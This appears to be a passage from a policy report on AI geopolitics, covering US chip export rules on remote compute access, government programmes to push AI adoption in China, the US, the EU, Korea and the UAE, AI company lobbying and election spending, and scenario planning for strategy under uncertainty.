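On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this route, which took effect three days later. Companies now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had nearly three times that capacity, so the limit is low enough to cover serious training projects. Operators cannot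 avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that takes on such customers later needs a licence for the chips it already owns (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many American companies there.

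The combination of policies is odd. In the spring a Chinese company could get approval to import 75,000 H200s, but a data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence to rent the same company more than about 750. This makes some sense if the aim is to keep Blackwell and Rubin chips away from Chinese developers, since foreign data centres were the developers' main legal source of these chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that Trump still said "selling the other chips is a good thing" on the day BIS issued the rule.

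BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which suggests that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover providing compute as a service, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. It now claims that its existing powers are enough, and that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data-centre company with large Chinese contracts has good reason to challenge both claims in court.

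The effects were quick. Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also held back some shipments to Chinese customers, because the same rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips and have foreign factories make them.

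The new rule is a better test of denial than anything since 2022, because it takes away compute that Chinese developers were already using. If the lead-centric claim about chips is right, their models should fall further behind in 2027, although stronger defences against distillation could have the same effect. The rule will also be a better test of Huawei than the H200 sales were, because Chinese companies that can neither rent Blackwell chips nor buy H200s will want every chip Huawei can make. If Chinese production then rises sharply, Huang was right about the downside of denial. If it rises no faster than before, manufacturing capacity was the limit, and the ban will have left Chinese developers with less compute without making Huawei much stronger.

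Both governments could still change the conditions of this test. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. The Chinese government could release the chips in Hong Kong, which would immediately reduce the loss of rented compute.

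## How do governments push AI adoption?

A country with plenty of chips can still have factories, hospitals and offices that make little use of AI. A firm may lack trained staff or usable data, its lawyers may not know what the law allows, or its managers may see no reason to use AI. Governments have a different policy tool for each of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Instrument | Example | Budget or target |
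|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and managers see no reason to act | Targets and mandates | China's AI Plus plan | "Penetration" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 |
| Public agencies lack the tools | Public procurement | US federal deal with OpenAI | ChatGPT at $1 per agency for a year |
| Running models costs too much | Subsidised compute | Shanghai's compute vouchers | 600 million yuan |
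| Too few people have the skills | Training | Singapore's national AI strategy | 15,000 AI specialists |
| Models lack an industry's data | Shared data | China's AI + Manufacturing plan | 100 industrial datasets by 2027 |
| Firms are unsure what the law allows | Legal certainty | The EU's AI Act Service Desk | €1 billion for the wider Apply AI strategy |

Removing one obstacle may not help much if another remains. For example, a rural Chinese hospital with free compute still needs patient records that a model can process.

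### What AI Plus asks for

The most ambitious of these programmes is AI Plus, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published on 26 August 2025. China's State Council's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) covers six fields:

- science and technology, from faster discovery to new research methods in philosophy
- industry, including farming and services
- consumption, such as smart cars, phones and household robots
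- people's livelihoods, meaning work, schooling, health and care
- governance, including city services, public tenders and policing
- global cooperation, mainly open-source technology and help for poorer countries.

Under China's plan, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and the country should have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan doesn't say what the percentages are a share of, though headlines abroad often described the 2030 target as AI in 90 per cent of the economy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, asked several people whether the target referred to the six fields or the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most added that the text was unclear, he reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* The United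 States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, an Australian analysis, likewise found no guidance on how officials should measure penetration.

How hard it is to reach 70 per cent by 2027 depends on what counts as adoption. People will raise the figure just by replacing their old phones if phones with built-in AI count, but 70 per cent is close to impossible if only factories that run agents in production count.

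The rest of the plan deals with the other obstacles. The State Council wants cheap cloud computing, better datasets, AI lessons at every level of education, and sites where firms can test applications before buying them. It also wants rules that allow for failed trials. Without them, officials might avoid any project that could embarrass them.

### How ministries and provinces respond

Sheehan calls this kind of plan "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials across the country look for ways to act on it because they expect this to bring better appraisals and faster promotion. Private investors then follow the subsidies. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund.

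The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates AI Plus. Ministries began to respond within days. The energy administration issued a plan with the NDRC in early September 2025, and an education plan followed (Hope, 2025, *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*).

The manufacturing plan is more concrete than AI Plus itself. Eight agencies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), wrote the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its targets for 2027 are 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 model enterprises for others to copy. The agencies expect large state-owned companies to go first and offer their plants as testing grounds. Expert teams are to visit factories, and local governments may hand out vouchers for compute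 and models.

MIIT also promotes the "all-in-one machines" that many Chinese hospitals bought in 2025 and left unconnected to their everyday software. A factory that buys one and leaves it unconnected will help its province meet a target without changing how the factory works.

Provinces then adapt the plan to local industry. In their new five-year plans, 27 provinces intend to build datasets, 23 to improve computing infrastructure, and 18 to pursue AI Plus across its six fields, according to People's Daily's *China’s 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). Ningxia, which makes wine, is planning datasets for its wine industry. Sichuan published a list of 71 user needs and 112 supplier offerings, according to People's Daily's *Multiple regions roll out New ‘AI Plus’ plans, boost applications*. One of the needs is a digital model of a liquor distillery, from fermentation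 to bottling. A list like this costs little and helps users find suppliers, since a distillery may not know which AI company to call.

Other local plans mostly repeat the national targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90 per cent target for 2030 and adds a local target, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

### Is there enough money?

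Sheehan doubts that call-and-response will work as well as it did for "Internet Plus", the 2015 campaign that AI Plus is named after. Local governments were rich then, largely from selling land. Fiscal revenue has fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors still remember the government's crackdown on technology companies.

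AI is also harder to adopt than a delivery app, which already worked and which a restaurant could join in an afternoon. Singer (2025) points out in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that a hospital needs months or years of development to fit AI to its procedures, its records and the law. He expects most projects to stall before that work is finished because nobody will fund them for long enough.

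China's central government has a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8.6 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Обемът на основната индустрия за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026). That equals a year of private investment at the 2024 rate, though the fund will presumably spend it over several years. Money for AI companies also does not necessarily pay for the slow work of adopting AI inside a hospital.

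Sheehan also gives the case against his own view. Cash is least scarce in places like Shanghai and Shenzhen, where most new uses of AI will start anyway. Some measures also cost almost nothing. For example, judges may read the plan as a hint to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, and agencies can release data they already own. He still leans towards pessimism, and if AI does spread quickly through China, he expects the cause to be an economic recovery, cheaper integration or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

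### What is known of results

Most published results are announcements by the ministries responsible. In July 2026 an MIIT official said that AI had reached more than 30 per cent of major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). In December another MIIT official gave the same figure for manufacturers above a minimum size (Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026)). Global Times is a state newspaper, and neither report defines adoption. The two figures cover different groups of firms, so they can't be compared to see whether use grew in between.

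If the target of 70 per cent by the end of 2027 applied to the December figure, that figure would have to rise by more than three percentage points a month. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 0.7 points a month over the past year, without a national target.

Use by individuals has grown much faster. By December 2025, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, had used generative AI in the previous six months, 353 million more than a year earlier, according to China Innovation Watch. DeepSeek's R1, a popular free model, seems to have done more for adoption that year than the AI Plus plan could have, since R1 came out in January and the plan appeared only in the last third of the year. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek's models by March.

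Much of this use is also shallow. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that text models and general assistants earn little inside China, although people do pay for AI video. Revenue is low partly because prices are low, but a factory that depended on an assistant would probably pay for a reliable one. Global Times itself mentions remaining problems, including high deployment costs and scattered, dissimilar uses.

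In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Arcesati proposes a better test, which is whether output per worker rises in each industry. Sheehan thinks such plans have most of their effect within about two years, which would make the test due by the second half of 2027.

Success would also bring problems. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against driverless cars, and AI Plus includes a line about assessing the risk to jobs. Singer predicted in 2025 that the plan would fall short, but in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer also takes seriously the possibility that it will bring large growth and social unrest together.

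### American purchases and exports

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, sets no target rate for AI adoption. It blames much of the slow progress on large, established organisations rather than on a shortage of models. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try AI under relaxed rules, and asks the government's standards institute to help measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks. AI Plus contains no similar request to measure productivity. The plan also calls for federal employees to have access to frontier models wherever their work could benefit.

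The purchasing deals followed within weeks. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed with OpenAI that any agency could have ChatGPT for $1 for the first year. This removes the cost of the software as an obstacle, though agencies must still pay for training, security reviews and changes to their procedures. OpenAI gains a large group of users who may be reluctant to switch when the price goes up. A private company would probably drop a tool that wasn't worth the full price, so renewals at that price will be better evidence of ChatGPT's value than the number of accounts opened for $1.

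The American AI Exports Program promotes adoption in other countries. Trump ordered it on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and American officials offer the approved packages to foreign buyers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says sellers may receive diplomatic support, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that the program excludes Chinese companies and technology.

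Priority in licensing became more valuable in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. By July companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That number shows sellers' interest, but for adoption to follow, a foreign hospital or ministry still has to buy a package and find a use for it.

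The reasoning resembles Huang's case for selling chips to China. The commerce official in charge of the programme wants the world's AI to run on "American technology, standards, and values" (U.S. Commerce Department (2026)). This approach is more likely to work with friendly countries than with China, because most of them have no chipmaker like Huawei to protect. But Chinese developers give away open-weight models, and the "global cooperation" part of AI Plus is meant to help poorer countries use them. A government that wants to avoid depending on either country could run a Chinese model on American chips. A complete American package is designed to prevent that combination.

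### Europe's strategy and two smaller states

In October 2025 the European Commission announced Apply AI, a strategy to increase AI use in the public sector and ten industries, including health care, energy and farming. Fewer than 14 per cent of EU businesses were using AI at the time, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*. The strategy has €1 billion in funding, a little over €2 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, but ANSA's *EU accelerates AI adoption in key economic sectors* (2025) reports that the money comes from existing programmes.

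The Commission therefore relies more on persuasion and clear rules. Its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) sets out an "AI First Policy" that encourages organisations to consider AI for their problems while weighing the risks. The AI Act Service Desk, which The Decoder describes as a central helpdesk, advises organisations on applying the EU's AI law. The desk is a cheap way to remove an obstacle that the EU partly created, but it helps only firms that already want to use AI and hesitate for legal reasons. The flagship projects are more specific and include AI-based screening centres for health care.

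South Korea has spent far more for its size. President Lee Jae-myung's proposed budget for 2026 included 10.1 trillion won for AI, about three times the previous year's amount. Of this, 2.6 trillion won, or roughly $35 per person, was for putting AI into industry, daily life and public services. Microsoft's estimate of South Korean AI use rose by more than half in about a year, but most of that rise came before April 2026, and agencies had hardly begun to spend the new money by then. The leading models' improvement in Korean explains the timing more easily than the budget does.

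The UAE has a stronger claim to have caused adoption, at least inside its own government. Abu Dhabi budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for a 2025–2027 digital strategy that aims for more than 200 AI applications in public services. A government that employs many of the country's office workers can give them AI directly, as Abu Dhabi has done with Copilot. The share of people using AI does not measure whether citizens now get permits or medical appointments faster, which would be worth tracking.

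### Do such programmes raise productive use?

Counting every firm in a programme exaggerates its effect, because some would have adopted AI anyway. Suppose a city gives 100 firms vouchers worth 10,000 yuan each, and 70 of the firms would have bought the same service without one. The city can report 100 adopters at 10,000 yuan each, but only 30 firms adopted because of the vouchers, so each additional adopter cost more than 33,000 yuan. An evaluation has to estimate what the firms would have done without the vouchers, and also whether the new users produce more.

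AI programmes are too recent for a long-run evaluation, but older schemes to spread technology offer some guidance. The closest American precedent is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that send advisers to small factories. In a 1999 study, the economist Ron Jarmin compared factories that used such centres with similar ones that did not. From 1987 to 1992, labour productivity grew by between 3.4 and 16 per cent more at the factories that got help, or about 0.7 to 3 per cent a year. The range is wide, and owners who ask for advice may be the ones most determined to improve. Jarmin tried to correct for this, but only choosing factories at random could rule it out.

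In an experiment in Pakistan, described in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), David Atkin and colleagues gave randomly chosen football manufacturers a new cutting tool that wasted less material. After more than a year, few were using it. The cutters earned a fixed sum for each piece, so learning to use the tool slowed them down and cost them money, while the owner kept the savings. The researchers then offered a cutter and a printer in some of the firms about a month's pay if they could show that they had mastered the new method, and adoption rose.

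The tool was free and it worked, so neither a subsidy nor a better tool would have helped much. An employee who expects AI to bring a heavier workload or dismissal has as little reason to make it succeed as the cutters had. Most of the instruments in the table cannot change that incentive, but an adviser inside the factory might notice it. This supports Ding's proposal for field services that help small businesses, as well as MIIT's visiting teams of experts in China, provided the advisers stay long enough to learn how a factory pays its workers.

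### Do targets reward the wrong thing?

Critics of targets say that people will raise whatever number their superiors count. For AI, that number is often the number of tokens that models process. China's National Data Administration reported that the country's daily token use rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by mid-2025, a 300-fold increase. The amount of useful work AI did probably grew by less.

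Suppose two accounts departments each process 1,000 invoices, one with a small model that uses 1,000 tokens per invoice and the other with a reasoning model that uses 20,000. By token count, the second department looks twenty times as advanced, although it has done the same work at a higher cost. A penetration target has a similar flaw, because a hospital counts as an adopter on the day its machine arrives, even if no one has used it yet.

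China's local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often with little regard for whether the local grid could supply them, according to *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University forum. In 2018 the AI targets of 18 provinces and cities together already far exceeded the national ones (MERICS, 2018). In 2026 an official at the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, told provinces to avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion", People's Daily reported.

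Those who defend state direction answer that the penetration targets matter as signals to officials and companies rather than as numbers to hit, and both Sheehan and Arcesati treat them as signals. Many individual projects will be wasteful, but if a technology is useful enough in enough places, the successful ones can make up for the rest. Sheehan, who watched Internet Plus closely, believes it made a real difference, with a wave of new companies that raised productivity and made government offices easier to deal with. The United States Studies Centre adds the example of Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan that did well in electric cars, trains and renewable energy and less well in aircraft and chips. Some of the waste may also be recoverable, because the new five-year plan is meant to send computing work to idle data centres.

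Targets do not always lead people to cheat. In a study by He and colleagues, engineers did not split up their work to meet their target for pull requests. The problems arose in code review, which the target did not cover.

This defence is strongest where customers can reject a bad product. Drivers who dislike an electric car buy a different one, so the weaker manufacturers close and some good ones remain from the many that were subsidised. But a state hospital that buys AI to please the provincial government can keep it for years without using it. Nobody learns from that waste unless someone checks, a year later, whether the doctors are using the AI.

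## Who gains from each view?

AI policies benefit some companies more than others. A government that wants more adoption buys software, one that wants a frontier lead helps companies build data centres, and one that controls exports decides who may buy chips. Companies spend heavily to influence these decisions, and several would gain from parts of both views.

### What each company sells

| Company | Main product | What it has argued for | How it would gain |
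|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Selling American chips worldwide, including to China | More customers |
| Anthropic | Frontier models | Chip controls and stricter rules for AI | Chinese rivals get less compute |
| OpenAI | Frontier models | Regulation by the federal government alone | One set of rules instead of fifty |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud computing and business software | American buyers first in line for chips | More chips for their own data centres |
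| Meta | Advertising | Freedom to publish open-weight models | Rivals find it harder to charge for theirs |
| Chinese developers | Cheap models, many of them open-weight | Open access to AI | Users abroad, despite a shortage of compute |

Nvidia still earns billions of dollars from China, but China's share of its revenue is shrinking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, China brought in $17 billion of the company's $130.5 billion revenue, or 13 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. In the three months to 26 July 2026, customers with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion, roughly 8 per cent (Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026)). Much of the rest comes from American companies competing to build the best models. Nvidia therefore profits from the lead-centric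 view at home while arguing for wide diffusion of its chips abroad.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so it loses no Chinese customers to chip controls, which may slow some of its competitors. American developers have also used competition with China as an argument for other kinds of help. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The same month OpenAI proposed lighter regulation in exchange for cooperating with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

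Microsoft profits from wider AI adoption, and it also publishes the best-known ranking of countries by AI use. The ranking places the United States 21st, which gives American officials a reason to buy more Microsoft software. Meta and the Chinese developers have a stake in the choice between resilience and nonproliferation, because strict nonproliferation could make it illegal for them to publish powerful models.

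### What they spend on lobbying

In 2025 Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total. These companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI at least once that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

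Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that Anthropic alone had spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia then raised its spending by more than half and narrowly overtook Anthropic. From July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.8 million, but the $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months (Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than the lower total for the other three companies combined.

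Anthropic's filing for that quarter lists export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, online safety for children, and a bill to make data-centre companies pay more of electricity costs. OpenAI discussed security tests for its best models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. That protection could matter for Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier, since competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel.

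As Exame points out, a company need not say in its filing whether it supports a bill it lists, and the amount it spent does not show that it got what it wanted. One also has to read the company's public statements to find out what it is asking for.

### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single, light set of national rules, which its spokesman says would help in "winning the race against China" (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Public First wants stricter oversight. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has provided half of the $80 million that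 Public First's affiliated nonprofit raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may have had little effect, because a gift for other work can free up the nonprofit's other money for campaigns.

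NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results, with two races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future has a higher success rate partly because it backed candidates in safe seats. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. But Leading the Future lost a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

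By late October the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's advertisements tended to discuss the economy or immigration rather than AI, so the election results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI policy. Donors also cannot be sure of a winner's loyalty. The group spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

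Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections, while Nvidia had no political action committee. The campaign money was mostly about how strictly to regulate AI at home. People who make or invest in frontier models funded much of the spending on both sides of that debate. The fight over chip exports took place mainly in Congress and the White House.

### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 senators added the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the act was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" (Tom's Hardware). Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act, according to The Straits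 Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

If Nvidia was right about supply, the Act would rarely have stopped a sale, because few American customers would have been waiting. Nvidia's strong opposition and the support of Microsoft and Amazon suggest that these companies expected some American customers to use their right to buy first. However, Nvidia may also have feared the paperwork and delays on every foreign order.

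The Senate passed its version in October. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were urging lawmakers to drop the measure. Huang met Trump and leading lawmakers on 3 December. The final defence bill left the Act out, which Huang called "wise". Five days after the meeting, Trump announced that China could buy H200s.

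This sequence fits the idea that Nvidia's lobbying succeeded, but the Act had other weaknesses. The House version of the defence bill had no similar provision, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, so supporters needed House negotiators to accept a new one. The White House also already favoured the direction in which Nvidia was pushing. The administration wanted the world to use American technology, and David Sacks had repeatedly argued for selling more chips to China.

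Jim Banks, the senator behind the Act, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia reported spending about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks probably counted the full year's total. In the final quarter, when Congress dropped the Act, Nvidia reported spending $1.46 million on lobbying. That lobbying covered topics including energy and quantum computing, according to Quiver Quantitative, which collects such filings.

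Lobbying filings also leave out other ways of winning favour. Representative Gregory Meeks has pointed to Nvidia's reported gift of $25 million towards a new White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 decision (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). The timing does not establish that the gift influenced the decision.

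### The same fight a year later

Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act, which the Senate included in its next defence bill in July. Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the act removed, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. This time the White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, although it did not endorse the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

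Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports about his personal relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and some reportedly believed that the executive was passing information to the Chinese government. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and the Chinese government denies the espionage claim. The Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about the executive when Huang resigned (The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026)).

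The allegations strengthened supporters of tighter controls just after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed in early December to put three measures into the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML. Congress still had to pass the final bill.

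Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so the first measure would mainly stop him, or the next president, from changing that policy alone. ASML's side also gained something, because the later draft of the Match Act lets companies ask for permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft would have forbidden. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

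Nvidia made much the same argument in both years and spent more on lobbying in 2026, so money alone does not explain why the results differed so much. In 2025 it only had to help the White House block a provision that the House had never adopted. By late 2026 the White House had helped write part of the text, and leaders of both parties wanted to pass it.

### Officials, think tanks and academics

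Outside the industry, defence agencies can ask for larger budgets if Congress believes in a race. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared official and public reactions to DeepSeek's R1. American officials took the Nvidia chips behind it as evidence that export controls leaked, while Chinese state media took them as evidence that a blockade had failed. Each reading supported what that government was already doing. Liu and Widder argue that people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race.

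Think tanks depend on donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, paid for CSET's launch in 2019 with a $55 million grant and has also funded work at RAND. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Both institutions have still published work at odds with the lead-centric view, which their funding might be expected to favour. RAND published the proposal for an "AI diffusion marathon" and Mazarr's case for gradual progress, and Lohn wrote at CSET that winning the race does not guarantee any military or economic benefit. A funder can still influence which questions researchers study, even if it does not influence their conclusions.

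Some writers gain more directly. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that bets on AI, so he profits if investors share his expectations. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor have built reputations on the argument that diffusion is slow, so being wrong would embarrass them. Narayanan and Kapoor have reduced this problem somewhat by saying in advance what evidence would count against their argument.

Safety organisations need their donors to believe that the danger is serious and the opposition strong. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He may have been right that most corporate lobbying favours light rules, but the Public First network spent slightly more on the elections than the Leading the Future network did.

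### What an interest proves

When a company has a stake in a policy, its position is easy to predict, so hearing it adds little information. Suppose Nvidia would be 95 per cent likely to call chip controls harmful if they were harmful, and 90 per cent likely to if they were not. Someone who started at 50 per cent should then be only about 51 per cent confident that the controls are harmful after hearing Nvidia say so. But Nvidia's stake is not evidence that the controls work. Its reasons and data may still be good, and other people can check them.

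Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had reason to oppose location rules for chips, which would make exports harder, and they said that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But in late 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some of its cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits. Tracking was evidently more practical than the industry had suggested, although software on cooperative customers' machines may do little to stop a determined smuggler.

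The evidence gives more support to Anthropic's case for chip controls, but only to part of it. Amodei argues that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, a claim that serves Anthropic's interests because it competes with them. Ding, who criticises the controls, also told the Senate that the shortage holds them back, and Z.ai reportedly postponed new models after it lost access to advanced chips. Amodei also expected companies with more chips to pull ahead once training became expensive, but measurements of the Chinese lag do not show this so far.

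A company is more believable when it argues for something that would cost it money. Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development and the stricter rules Anthropic supports could both reduce the company's sales. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, also accepted outside audits that will cost them money.

Even these positions may bring long-term benefits. Strict rules burden large developers less than small ones, an agreed slowdown would make it harder for competitors to overtake the leaders, and a voluntary accord may persuade Congress that no law is needed. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by leaving a large, profitable market before a government or a rival forced it out. Nvidia's halt in shipments to China does not qualify, because Chinese import limits had already made that business unattractive.

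## What strategy makes sense if neither view is certain?

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone can show whether a frontier lead or wide use matters more. Power stations and training programmes take years to produce benefits, and the two camps' forecasts for the years before 2029 barely differ. Several American strategists have therefore tried to plan for more than one future.

### Eight possible worlds

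Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, sort possible futures with three questions. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman used to build AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, good at some tasks and poor at others. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption. With two answers to each question, there are eight worlds, and the essay has advice for the United States in each:

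| | China races to the frontier | China concentrates on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | An arms race: mobilise industry and tighten chip controls as far as possible | The United States leads alone: guard the models, share them with allies, slow down for safety |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Dangerous AI spreads widely: stay at the frontier and strengthen defences | A brief American lead: use it to build defences, and invest in robotics |
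| Limited AI, hard to copy | A long research contest: fund science steadily and spread AI quickly | A comfortable American lead: concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | A contest to spread AI: finance American systems abroad and publish some models | AI resembles earlier technologies: make American systems the usual choice worldwide |

The lead-centric view fits the top row and the diffusion-centric view fits the bottom one. Few people argue for the middle rows, which makes them useful to think about. For example, if superintelligence is easy to copy, the first country to build it has only a short time to protect its networks and hospitals before others have it too.

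An all-out race makes most sense in the top left world, where superintelligence is possible, it is hard to copy, and China races. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of these are 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If the three are independent, that world has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 per cent. But Sullivan and Feldman point out that China's choice will depend partly on how its leaders answer the first two questions. If China would be 80 per cent likely to race when the first two conditions hold, the probability rises to nearly 10 per cent.

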